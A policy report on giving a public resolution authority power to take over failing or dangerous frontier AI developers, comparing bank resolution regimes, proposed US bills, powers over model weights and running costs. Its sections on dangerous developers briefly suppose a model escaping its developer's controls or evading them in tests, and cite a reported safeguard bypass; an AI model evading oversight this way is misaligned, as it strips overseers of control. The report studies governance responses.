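# Choosing and equipping a resolution authority for frontier AI developers

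## What a resolution authority does, and why AI developers might need one

Resolution is a public authority's use of special legal powers to take control of a failing firm, keep its vital services running and sell, restructure or close it. The law designates a resolution authority in advance to plan and carry out this work. Governments developed resolution mainly for banks, and most of today's regimes date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis. More recently, several writers have proposed something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI resolution would mean taking temporary public control of such a company, because of insolvency or danger, to secure, continue, hand over or wind down its operations.

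### Why bankruptcy is too slow for a bank

An ordinary company that cannot pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court. The court stops creditors from seizing assets, and the parties then spend months or years settling who gets what. In the United States, a firm that hopes to survive uses Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, and its managers usually keep running it while they negotiate with creditors. Several large airlines have kept flying through Chapter 11. Under Chapter 7, a trustee closes the firm and sells its assets.

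A bank cannot wait in this way, because much of what it owes is its customers' money. Freezing a large bank's assets would put tens or hundreds of billions of dollars out of reach for months or years, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Businesses with accounts there could not pay wages. Depositors know this and withdraw at the first sign of trouble, which can bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived. *Bank resolution key issues and local perspectives*, a 2019 guide, therefore says bank resolution should differ from standard corporate insolvency.

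The international standard for resolving failing financial institutions is the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. It adopted the standard in 2011, and the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed it that November. The 2024 revision left the standard's twelve core attributes unchanged.

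Under the standard, the authority starts work while the firm is healthy. It has access to the firm for planning, the largest banks keep plans for their own failure (often called living wills), and officials regularly assess whether those plans would work. If the firm gets into trouble, the authority steps in before the firm's debts exceed its assets and before its shareholders' stake is wiped out, because a run would usually start before insolvency could be proved.

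The takeover itself can be done over a weekend. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal by the think tank New Consensus for failed banks and AI companies, describes the usual process in the United States. On Friday evening, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) becomes the bank's receiver, legally taking the place of its owners and managers. On Monday morning, the branches open and accounts work as before. New Consensus counts more than 500 bank resolutions since 2008, though in most of them the FDIC sold the bank's business directly to another bank.

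The authority can resolve a bank over a weekend only because it has powers that ordinary buyers and creditors lack. It can dismiss directors, override shareholder votes and move selected assets and debts to a new owner without anyone's consent. It can temporarily stop the bank's trading partners from cancelling contracts on the ground that resolution has begun, and it can require other companies in the same group to keep supplying essential services. If no buyer is ready, it can set up a bridge company, which is a temporary, publicly controlled company that holds the working business until the authority sells or closes it. It can also carry out a bail-in, which means writing down the bank's debts or turning them into shares so that investors bear the loss. Whatever is not worth keeping goes into an orderly liquidation.

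### The three banking authorities

The Financial Stability Board calls on each jurisdiction to have "a designated administrative authority or authorities" responsible for these powers. That body should have operational independence, adequate resources, and the expertise to deal with large and complex firms. The law should also protect its staff from liability for what they do in good faith, since people who fear a lawsuit may hesitate when they need to act quickly.

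The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the main resolution authority in the United States. Congress created it in 1933 to insure bank deposits, and it acts as receiver for insured banks that fail. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also allows it to wind down a failing financial holding company if bankruptcy would threaten financial stability.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is an EU agency in Brussels that began work in 2015. It plans for the failure of the largest banks in the euro area, and national resolution authorities carry out its decisions.

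The Bank of England has been Britain's resolution authority since the Banking Act 2009. It is also the central bank and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, the main supervisor of banks while they are healthy. It therefore keeps its resolution staff separate from its supervisors.

### When an AI developer runs out of money

None of these bodies has a mandate over AI developers, and a developer that became insolvent today would go through ordinary bankruptcy. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should instead turn both companies into public institutions if investors conclude that they will never earn an adequate return. They would split each company in two. Its research and product work would become something like a national laboratory,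 overseen by Congress, and its computing operations would become a regulated utility with local or regional ownership, like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and pay would fall to civil service levels.

Schneier and Sanders propose where the companies should end up, but not how they would get there. They name no agency to take control on the day of failure, keep the models running for customers or guard them in the meantime. Their pay rule could also leave a public laboratory with ageing models and too few researchers to build new ones. They observe that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, so much of a developer's worth lies in its researchers, and they accept that researchers who dislike the new salaries will leave. Permanent public ownership is also only one possible outcome of AI resolution, which could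 equally end in a sale or an orderly closure.

People disagree about whether a failed developer needs special treatment at all. New Consensus argues that bankruptcy suits these companies badly, for several reasons. A developer's main asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A court that sells assets to the highest bidder might pass the weights to a hostile state, or users' intimate conversations to data brokers. A Chapter 7 closure would also cut off inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, for every hospital, bank or agency that relied on it.

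The Open Markets Institute takes the opposite view. It argues that because technology companies hold no deposits, Chapter 11 is adequate for those that run short of cash, and that special treatment would reward companies for growing too big to fail. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a related point in November 2025: the country had at least five major frontier companies, and others would take the place of one that failed (Stocktwits, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025). Thirteen House Democrats adopted much the same position a year later. Their non-binding H.Res. 1642 would send insolvent AI firms to ordinary bankruptcy and failing financial firms to their existing resolution process (Manríquez, *‘Let Them Fail’*, 2026).

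The sceptics are right that an AI developer's failure would not lock up the public's savings. New Consensus's warning about a sudden shutdown applies mainly to Chapter 7, since a company in Chapter 11 normally keeps operating. The US government can already block a foreign purchase on national security grounds, including one arranged through a bankruptcy court. Two narrower problems remain. Chapter 11 exists to preserve value for creditors, and it gives no public body the job of protecting the weights from theft while staff are leaving and security budgets are shrinking. It also works only if somebody lends the company enough to pay its computing bills.

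### When a developer is dangerous

The other reason to take control of a developer is that it has become dangerous, even if it is solvent. A model might have escaped the developer's controls, thieves might be copying its weights, or managers might be refusing to stop something that officials consider catastrophic. Banking offers no close parallel, because bank authorities step in when a firm's finances are failing. An authority for this case would need people who can secure weights, halt running systems and judge whether it is safe to restart them, whereas a bank's resolution authority relies mostly on lawyers, accountants and specialists in valuing and selling assets.

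The US government has already intervened against a solvent developer, though far short of a takeover. In 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model temporarily restricted after learning of a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and that it remains unclear who has the authority to make it. The article predicts that the United States will increase its control in stages, through reporting duties, conditions on release and closer ties with defence agencies. It treats seizure as an option for a crisis, partly because seizure would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

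A developer can also be dangerous and insolvent at the same time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion, from a catastrophe that a model had helped to cause, would have bankrupted most frontier start-ups at the time. The possible exception was Anthropic, then worth roughly $60 billion, which might have been able to raise more money. Valuations have risen since then, and the Open Markets Institute put Anthropic's at $380 billion in 2026. The liability would now have to be much larger to bankrupt these companies, but a disaster on that scale would also frighten the investors whose money they needed. An authority equipped to handle only one of these problems could face both.

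### What the law provides so far

Searches up to early December 2026 found no law or introduced bill that names a resolution authority for AI developers. The searches covered the United States more closely than Britain or the EU.

The closest proposal is a draft act by the think tank New Consensus. It would create a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", either as a new agency or as a division of the FDIC. A council of agency heads would designate in advance the technology companies whose failure would do the widest damage. If one of them failed, FDIC-Tech would become its receiver, remove its managers, bar the deletion or transfer of its code and weights, and run it as a bridge company. Levies on advanced chips, large training runs and the designated companies would fund this. Unlike in bank resolution, every failed developer would then become a public research institute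 rather than return to private hands. The plan would apply only to financial failure, so it would not cover a dangerous developer that could pay its debts.

The bills that do address danger let officials stop a model but leave the company under its owners' control. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, in *House lawmakers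 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

An order of this kind works only if the developer's own managers and engineers obey it. It puts nobody new in charge of the weights and does nothing for customers who lose a service. The FRONTIER Act would also make its orders the only way any federal body could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed the Act in that form, a later law creating an AI resolution authority would probably have to amend it.

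### Whether to name a body in advance

The main argument for designating an authority in advance is speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, notes that mechanisms borrowed from other fields assume risks that are slower and mostly reversible. A bank authority that acts a few days late may lose money that can be replaced, but nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied and shared. An authority that had to settle its legal basis, find engineers and obtain security clearances after the alarm was raised would act too late to help.

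Preparation also helps officials make better choices. In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) warns that if Congress legislated in a rush after a crash, it would shelve the reforms that take time to work out. If rules were published beforehand, investors, customers and staff would know what to expect. The blueprint in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) pairs an emergency power over AI with prompt review by a judge. Courts can review a decision much more easily when the test it must meet is already set out in law.

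Designating a resolution authority does not ensure that it will act, however. The legal scholar Jeffery Zhang, in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, points out that American regulators have never used the special liquidation power that Congress gave the FDIC in 2010. In his account, no official wants to discover during a panic that an untested tool does not work. He would extend the regime to somewhat smaller firms so that regulators could practise where less is at stake. Frontier AI offers few chances to practise, because it has only a handful of developers and none has yet failed. An AI resolution authority would have to get most of its experience from exercises or from handling the collapse of smaller AI companies.

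The first objection to a resolution authority is that a government with a standing power may be tempted to use it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government with a takeover team on call and a loosely worded danger test would have had more leverage in that dispute, even if it never sent the team in. The Cairo Review adds that each increase in Washington's leverage makes Chinese open-source models more attractive to customers abroad, who may value a supply that US officials cannot interrupt.

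Investors may object too. Bank shareholders accept that an authority can wipe them out over a weekend, but their banks get deposit insurance and access to central bank lending in return, which AI developers do not. Investors can also estimate the risk of insolvency from published accounts, while a finding of danger might rest on classified evidence. The terms could be severe. Under the valuation formula from New Consensus, for example, the state would pay nothing for goodwill or future earnings. Such rules are meant to manage a company's failure, but they could hasten it if they raised the cost of capital for a company that already depended on new funding.

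These objections bear mostly on how a legislature writes the power. A narrow trigger, a short time limit and quick access to a judge would answer much of the fear of misuse, and compensation for the owners of a solvent company would answer part of the investors' complaint. Leaving the post vacant would not keep the state out, as the Fable 5 episode showed. It would mean that whichever officials happened to be involved decided the matter under rules they made up at the time. That tips the balance towards naming a body, provided that the body is fit for the work. Five selection tests, adapted from what the Financial Stability Board expects of a bank resolution authority, help to judge whether a candidate is:

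1. Has it the legal power to take control of a developer, or would it need a new law?
2. Can it act within days, including at a weekend?
3. Has it technical staff who can secure model weights and keep inference running, or stop it safely?
4. Has it the money to pay a developer's wages, electricity and computing bills while it is in charge?
5. Is it independent, both of politicians who might want to use the power against a company and of the developers themselves?

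## Who decides to take over a bank, and what the law then allows

The law usually divides the takeover of a bank among several bodies. A supervisor finds that the bank is failing, and the resolution authority carries out the takeover, which a minister, a court or another institution may have to approve first. The division varies. In the United States, one official can close a small bank without asking anyone else, while a large financial group enters resolution only after two boards and the Treasury Secretary have considered the case, as well as a judge if the company objects.

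### An ordinary American bank

An American bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state, and the authority that granted the charter normally decides when to close the bank. For a national bank, that authority is the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads a bureau of the Treasury. Under federal law (*12 USC 191*), the Comptroller can appoint a receiver without notice or a hearing, and if the bank is insured, the receiver must be the FDIC. The bank then has 30 days to challenge the appointment in court. A state bank's supervisor closes it under state law and offers the FDIC the role of receiver, which the FDIC may accept.

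The Comptroller needs only one of the thirteen main grounds in Title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Banks and Banking*) to have a bank taken over. Most of the grounds are financial, such as owing more than the bank owns, being unable to meet withdrawals or having too little capital. Others concern conduct, such as wilfully breaking a final cease-and-desist order, concealing records, refusing to let examiners see them or being guilty of money laundering. In principle, regulators can therefore take over a solvent bank that defies them. The conduct grounds offer a partial precedent for taking over an AI developer that is dangerous but solvent.

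If the chartering authority hesitates, the FDIC's board may appoint the FDIC as receiver on its own initiative. It must first consult the bank's supervisors, and it may act only when one of the grounds exists and the appointment would reduce losses to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Banks pay into this fund, and the FDIC uses it to protect insured depositors.

The FDIC can also take over a bank as conservator. A receiver winds up the bank, whereas a conservator runs it and tries to restore it to sound condition, while the bank's usual supervisor continues to oversee it. Conservatorship is the closer model for a developer that is dangerous but solvent, since the aim might be to correct the problem and hand the company back.

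A receiver must choose whether to sell the bank, run it for a time or pay off its depositors. The least-cost test in the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to pick whichever way of protecting insured deposits costs the Deposit Insurance Fund least. FDIC staff compare the options in present value, discounting future payments and receipts to what they are worth today, and must keep a record of their assumptions for at least five years. The FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if doing so would increase the fund's loss.

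Suppose a bank holds $8 billion of insured deposits and $2 billion of uninsured deposits, and its assets would fetch $9 billion in a liquidation. The two groups of depositors rank equally, so each would recover 90 per cent. The FDIC would pay the insured depositors $8 billion, recover $7.2 billion in their place and lose $0.8 billion. If another bank offered to take on all the deposits in return for the assets and $0.7 billion from the FDIC, the FDIC would lose less than in a liquidation and the uninsured depositors would lose nothing. But if a rival bidder would take only the insured deposits, at a cost to the FDIC of $0.5 billion, the FDIC would have to accept that bid and leave the uninsured depositors with a loss.

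The systemic risk exception lifts this restriction. At least two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must recommend it in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then determine that following the least-cost test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that a different course would limit the harm. The Secretary must notify Congress within three days, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviews the decision. The FDIC recovers any resulting loss through a special charge on the industry.

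Regulators used the exception in March 2023 to guarantee the uninsured deposits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, objects that Congress had capped deposit insurance to limit such guarantees, and had signalled that it wanted to approve broad schemes itself through a joint resolution. The episode suggests that a two-thirds vote is a modest check when everyone voting is responsible for stopping the same panic. An AI statute might have a similar weakness if it relied on several security agencies to confirm one another's judgment that there is an emergency.

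### A large American financial company

Many large banks belong to holding companies, which own securities firms, foreign businesses and other subsidiaries as well as the bank. The FDIC's ordinary powers cover only the insured bank, and the rest of the group normally goes through bankruptcy. The alternative is Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) explains. The decision passes through five steps:

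1. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the FDIC's board each vote on whether to recommend a takeover, and each needs two thirds of its serving members. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* provision, the recommendation must explain why bankruptcy is not appropriate and assess the chances of a private rescue. If the company is mainly a securities firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. For an insurance group, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must agree.
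2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and decides whether the case meets seven criteria. Among other things, the company must be in default or in danger of it, its failure under ordinary law must threaten serious damage to US financial stability, and no private alternative must be available.
3. The Secretary informs the company. If its directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. The U.S. Code shields directors who consent in good faith from claims by shareholders and creditors, which removes one reason for them to resist.
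4. If the directors refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the company can oppose it at a confidential hearing. The court has 24 hours. If it has not ruled by then, the petition succeeds automatically.
5. The FDIC takes control. The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime.

Under the U.S. Code, the judge reviews only the Secretary's findings that the company is in default or in danger of it and that it is a financial company. The judge can reject these findings only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that gives officials wide latitude. The judge does not consider whether the company's failure would endanger financial stability, which is the most debatable of the seven findings. If the judge rejects the petition, the Secretary immediately receives written reasons and can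 file a corrected version.

Congress wanted petitions kept secret because news of one could start a run, so anyone who recklessly reveals one faces up to five years in prison. Accountability comes mostly after the receiver is appointed. The Secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours, the FDIC must publish a report within 60 days, and the Comptroller General reviews the case. The receivership ends after three years, although the FDIC can obtain two one-year extensions and more time to finish lawsuits.

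Title II, as it stands, would not cover an AI developer. Apart from bank holding companies and firms that the Federal Reserve supervises, a company generally qualifies only if at least 85 per cent of its revenue comes from financial activities.

### A large bank in the euro area

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014), the SRB's decision process normally begins with the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. The ECB consults the SRB and then declares that a bank is "failing or likely to fail". A bank meets this test if it has broken the terms of its licence badly enough to lose it, owes more than it owns, cannot pay its debts or needs exceptional public support, or if it will soon be in one of these positions. If the ECB does not make this finding, the SRB can, but it must first tell the ECB and give it up to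 three days to respond.

The SRB's executive session, a small group of its full-time leaders joined by the national authorities concerned, then assesses the conditions in *Article 18 — Resolution procedure*, reprinted by Lexparency. Besides the finding of failure, there must be no reasonable prospect that a private rescue or action by the supervisor would save the bank in time. Resolution must also be in the public interest, which means that it is necessary and proportionate to achieve aims such as keeping critical services running, and that ordinary insolvency would not achieve them to the same extent. A failing bank that does not pass the public interest test goes into insolvency under national law.

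If the bank meets all the conditions, the SRB adopts a resolution scheme. This document places the bank in resolution, names the tools the authorities will use and states how much money they may draw from the resolution fund. The SRB sends the scheme to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a 24-hour period begins.

The Commission can endorse the scheme or object to the SRB's discretionary choices. If it objects to those choices, the SRB has eight hours to amend the scheme. Some other objections must go to the Council, where the governments of the member states vote. According to the European Parliament's summary of the procedure, the Commission has 12 hours to propose that the Council reject the scheme as unnecessary in the public interest. It can also ask the Council to rule on a material change in the amount of money from the fund. The Council decides by simple majority, and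 the Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016 228* (2016) provides for a written vote because the deadline is tight. If the Council rejects the scheme on public interest grounds, the bank goes into national insolvency.

National resolution authorities then carry out the scheme, because national law gives them the powers they need over the bank's shares, contracts and managers. If a national authority does not comply, the SRB can give orders directly to the bank.

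### The Meroni doctrine

The Commission and the Council take part in the decision largely because of the Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. The doctrine comes from a 1958 judgment of the European Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that taxed steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill.

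The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy. That would transfer responsibility to people to whom the treaties had not given it. The court took a more flexible view in 2014, when it upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to restrict short selling in an emergency. It reasoned that the legislation set precise conditions for using the power and that judges could review its use.

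Deciding whether a bank's collapse would harm the public, and who should bear the losses, involves a good deal of discretion. So although the SRB designs the scheme, the Commission and sometimes the Council take responsibility for its discretionary parts. In 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the Spanish bank Banco Popular, that a scheme becomes legally binding through the Commission's endorsement, so anyone who wants it annulled must sue the Commission, not the SRB.

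The arrangement reduces the SRB's independence by letting governments block a scheme at the last moment, although the Parliament's summary maintains that the procedure strengthens the SRB's operational independence. An EU body that could seize an AI developer would face the same legal limit, which would probably constrain it more. Officials have decades of data on bank failures but only a few years' experience of frontier AI, so it would be harder to write precise criteria for a dangerous model than for an insolvent bank.

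The EU's *Amending Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 as regards early intervention measures* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changes the conditions for resolution and how authorities pay for it. Most of the regulation will apply from 11 May 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The SRB welcomed the reform for giving it more options when smaller and mid-sized banks are in trouble.

### A bank in Britain

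The Banking Act 2009 sets four conditions for using resolution powers, and it gives different people the job of judging them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), as the bank's supervisor, decides whether the bank is failing or likely to fail, after consulting the resolution side of the Bank of England. The Bank of England, as resolution authority, decides the other three:

- no other action is reasonably likely to rescue the bank in time;
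- using the powers is necessary in the public interest, having regard to aims such as financial stability, the continuity of banking services and the protection of depositors and public funds;
- winding up the bank would not achieve those aims to the same extent.

Before deciding these points, the Bank must consult the PRA, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Since the PRA is part of the Bank, Britain divides supervision and resolution between departments of a single institution. The division is still useful because supervisors who have approved a bank's plans for years may be slow to admit that it is failing, while resolution officials might be too ready to use their powers. Keeping both in one institution makes it easier to share information and act quickly, but it provides a weaker check than a separate institution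 would.

The Bank needs the Treasury's consent if a resolution is likely to have implications for public funds. Only the Treasury can take a bank into temporary public ownership, which is a last resort. Neither Parliament nor a judge has to approve an ordinary resolution beforehand.

The Bank tries to work out years in advance which banks would need resolution. Dave Ramsden, the deputy governor responsible for resolution, says in his speech *The evolution of the Bank's approach to resolution* (Ramsden, 2026) that insolvency is unsuitable where the authorities must be certain that critical services will continue. Since January 2026 the Bank has generally expected to use resolution powers on banks above a range of £25 billion to £40 billion in assets, up from £15 billion to £25 billion, though it judges each case individually. An authority listing the AI developers that would need resolution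 would have to consider not only their assets but also how many essential services depend on their models and how dangerous those models would be in the wrong hands.

### What each authority can do once it is in charge

The American authorities must meet quite different tests for an ordinary bank and for a Title II company, but the FDIC's powers afterwards are similar in both cases. The SRB and the Bank of England have much the same tools as each other.

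| | FDIC: ordinary bank | FDIC: Title II | SRB with national authorities | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace managers | Yes | Must remove those responsible for the failure | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer assets and debts without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create a bridge company | Yes, for two years, extendable to five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bail-in | No direct power | No direct power, but creditors can receive shares in a successor company | Yes | Yes |
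| Demand information beforehand | Yes, through examinations and plans | Yes, through living wills | Yes, including inspections | Yes |
| Least that creditors should receive | Their share in a liquidation | Their share under Chapter 7 | Their share in insolvency | Their share in insolvency |
| Court review | After the takeover | Before it, if the company objects, and on appeal | After the takeover | After the takeover |

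American law achieves most of this through succession. As receiver, the FDIC takes over all the rights of the company's former owners and managers, and can run the business, sell it or break it up. Title II also ends shareholders' and creditors' claims on the company's assets, except for their right to whatever payment the law allows.

The FDIC can set up a bridge company before the failure if it expects to need one. It appoints the directors of a bridge bank and sets their pay and that of the senior managers. A bridge bank is not a federal agency, and working for one does not by itself make someone a federal employee. This matters for AI developers because their researchers could easily find jobs elsewhere. Schneier and Sanders would put a failed developer's staff on civil service pay, but the state can control a company temporarily without doing that, as it does with a bridge bank.

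Bail-in instead leaves the company in place and changes who owns it. Valuing the losses and dividing up the new shares takes longer than a weekend, so the Bank of England has adopted an additional method, set out in its updated guidance (Bank of England, 2026). Creditors can first receive an interest that they cannot trade, which represents a possible right to shares or to the proceeds of selling them, and they learn their final allocation later.

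The FDIC has no such power over an ordinary bank, and Title II forbids it to take shares in the failed company. But it can reach a similar result by moving the working business into a bridge company, leaving most of the debts behind, and later giving creditors shares in the company that emerges. Under the single-point-of-entry strategy, only the parent company goes into receivership, and its subsidiaries keep operating. Bail-in depends on having enough suitable debt to convert. Ramsden puts the loss-absorbing resources of British banks subject to bail-in at more than £430 billion. An AI developer that had raised most of its money from shareholders would have much less debt to convert, so bail-in would be less useful.

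When the FDIC is receiver, the freeze on cancelling contracts lasts 90 days, with some exceptions. Holders of derivatives and similar financial contracts have to wait only until 5 p.m. on the next business day, unless the FDIC has transferred their contracts to a sound firm by then. A developer's agreements with data-centre companies would resemble the contracts covered by the 90-day freeze. The longer period would help, because moving a frontier model to another provider in a day would be very difficult.

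Powers to demand information matter most before a failure. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can impose penalties if a large American bank's living will is inadequate. *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies* reports that after finding fault with Wells Fargo's 2015 plan, the two agencies barred the bank from setting up international bank entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it corrected the problems. In Britain, the Bank of England and the PRA assess the eight largest banks' preparations and publish the results. The next round will test whether the banks can keep operating through a simulated resolution on a realistic timetable.

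### Protection for owners and creditors

The main financial safeguard is the rule that no creditor should end up worse off than in insolvency. If a failed bank owes a supplier £100,000, and the supplier would have recovered £30,000 in insolvency but receives only £20,000 in resolution, it is entitled to another £10,000. In Britain and the euro area, an independent valuer makes the comparison afterwards. American law achieves a similar result by setting the creditor's claim against the FDIC at what a liquidation would have paid. The FDIC may pay some creditors more if that reduces its own losses, without owing the others anything extra.

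Courts can review these decisions, but seldom in time to stop one. American law bars judges from restraining the FDIC as receiver except where the statute provides for it. A bank can ask a court to remove the FDIC, whereas a Title II company that loses its case and its appeals can seek only money. In Britain and the EU, shareholders and creditors can challenge a takeover after it happens, but by then a buyer may already be running the bank. Legislators accept this because a bank that reopened on Monday under its old owners, after a judge had reversed the decision, would probably face another run. Money can usually make up for a mistaken bank takeover, but it could not make up for wrongly giving a developer's model weights to a competitor, because the competitor would still know what it had learned from them.

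### Certifying, approving and executing an AI takeover

A statute on AI resolution would have to assign the same three jobs: certifying that the trigger has occurred, approving the takeover, and carrying it out.

In an insolvency, the certifier could apply a test close to the one for banks. In a case of danger, it would have to judge technical evidence, such as logs that show someone copying the weights or test results that show a model evading its controls. Predictions of catastrophe are hard to prove at short notice. Following the conduct grounds in American banking law, the statute could list specific acts that may be easier to prove, such as hiding safety incidents, refusing entry to inspectors or ignoring a final order to stop a model. These grounds would cover a company whose managers refuse to act, the case where an ordinary stop order is least likely to work. They would not cover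 every danger, because a developer can lose control of a model while cooperating fully. Just as the FDIC can appoint itself, a second body could have the power to certify, in case the first is too close to the developer or too slow.

The approver should be independent of the certifier, and a 24-hour limit is a reasonable model for the main decision. But Title II's narrow review would be a poor fit. If a judge could examine only whether a firm counted as an AI developer and whether officials had followed the procedure, nobody outside the government would test the claim of danger on which the case rested. The judge would need permission to see classified evidence and help from independent technical experts. A thief could copy the weights within those 24 hours, so the certifier would also need the power to freeze the developer's systems immediately. The freeze would lapse unless the judge confirmed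 it. In the EU, the Meroni doctrine would probably require the Commission or the Council to approve the takeover, with judges reviewing it afterwards.

The body that executes the decision would inherit the company's legal rights through succession, as the FDIC does. That would make it the lawful owner of the weights without necessarily giving it control of them. Anyone who still held a copy or an administrator's password could continue to use it. The statute would therefore have to add powers that banking law either lacks or leaves unstated:

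- to take custody of all copies of the model weights, including backups and copies that cloud companies or business partners hold, and to forbid anyone to copy, move or delete them;
- to obtain passwords, encryption keys and administrator accounts from the company's staff and suppliers, and to cancel everyone else's access;
- to control the developer's computing accounts, and to prevent cloud companies, data centres and electricity suppliers from cutting it off as long as the authority pays for what it uses;
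- to pause, limit or restart training and inference, including where another company offers the model to its own customers;
- to preserve and examine source code, training data, safety tests and system logs;
- to inspect the company while it is healthy, demand an up-to-date list of weights, key holders and essential suppliers, and require it to rehearse a handover;
- to choose a buyer on grounds of security as well as price, and to destroy the weights if no safe owner exists.

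Two of the bank rules would need replacing. The first, the least-cost test, protects an insurance fund, and AI developers have no such fund. An AI authority bound by this test might have to sell the weights to a careless buyer. The statute would instead have to rank the authority's aims, presumably with preventing serious harm first and keeping essential services running second. The second rule lets the authority succeed to the failed firm's records and assets. Applied to an AI developer, it would give the government millions of users' private conversations and a powerful model that it could use for its own purposes, so the statute would also have to restrict what the authority could do with them.

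Compensation would also need a different baseline. Comparison with liquidation makes sense for an insolvent bank, whose shareholders would normally have received nothing. For a solvent developer, it could leave the owners uncompensated for most of the value of a healthy business. A fairer baseline would be what the company would have been worth if the state had used its other lawful powers. If officials could have ordered a dangerous model offline anyway, the owners would have no claim for income lost while it was off, but they could claim for damage caused by the takeover itself.

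Several of these powers would not automatically apply abroad. A developer may keep weights in foreign data centres, and an order from its home government would bind a company there only if local law recognised it. Banking authorities have spent years on such problems. Before the Bank of England could rely on its new bail-in method, it sought assurance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could give investors the interim rights without registering those rights under American securities law. The heads of the American, British and euro-area authorities also rehearse a joint response to the failure of a global bank. An AI authority would need similar agreements with every country that hosted a significant copy of a developer's weights.

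Finally, the statute would need a deadline. Bank law allows a bridge bank two years, with extensions, and a Title II receivership three years. Frontier models lose much of their value within months, so an AI authority that took that long might have little left to sell or hand back. A limit of a few months, renewable by a judge, would fit the technology better and make it harder for a government to turn temporary control into permanent ownership.

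## Staff, running costs and the money for a takeover

A resolution authority pays its planners, lawyers and valuers every year, whether or not any firm fails. When a firm does fail, the authority may need billions within days to keep it running or cover its losses. Banking laws keep this money separate from running costs, which come out of an annual budget. The money for a takeover comes from a resolution fund, which the authority has either saved up or can borrow. The SRB's budget for 2026 is €173 million, and its resolution fund holds more than €81 billion.

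### What the authorities cost to run

The published figures for the three bank authorities cover different things, so a simple ranking would mislead.

| | FDIC | SRB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $311 million (2026 budget) | €173.1 million (2026 budget) | £22 million (2025/26 spending) |
| What the figure covers | Two resolution divisions | The whole agency, with a reserve for crises | Resolution work only |
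| Staff | 686 authorised posts | 506 posts and 27 seconded national experts | Perhaps 135, estimated from the cost |
| What it leaves out | Lawyers and IT staff in other divisions | National resolution authorities | Supervisors and other departments that help in a crisis |
| Who pays | Insured banks | Banks in the SRB's area | Financial firms, through a levy |

The FDIC's proposed budget for 2026 gives $202.1 million and 368 posts to the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, which sells or closes failed banks and manages what is left of them. Another $109.0 million and 318 posts go to the Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution, which plans for the failure of the largest groups. Part of that money pays for supervision, because the division also monitors these groups while they are healthy, while many of the lawyers and IT specialists who work on bank failures belong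 to other divisions. The FDIC also breaks down its budget by purpose, which puts receivership management at $485 million across the agency, about a fifth of the total. The two divisions' combined $311 million is easier to match to identifiable staff, but the $485 million is probably closer to what the work costs. The board approved the overall budget of $2.49 billion as proposed in December 2025, according to the agency's newsletter (FDIC (2025)).

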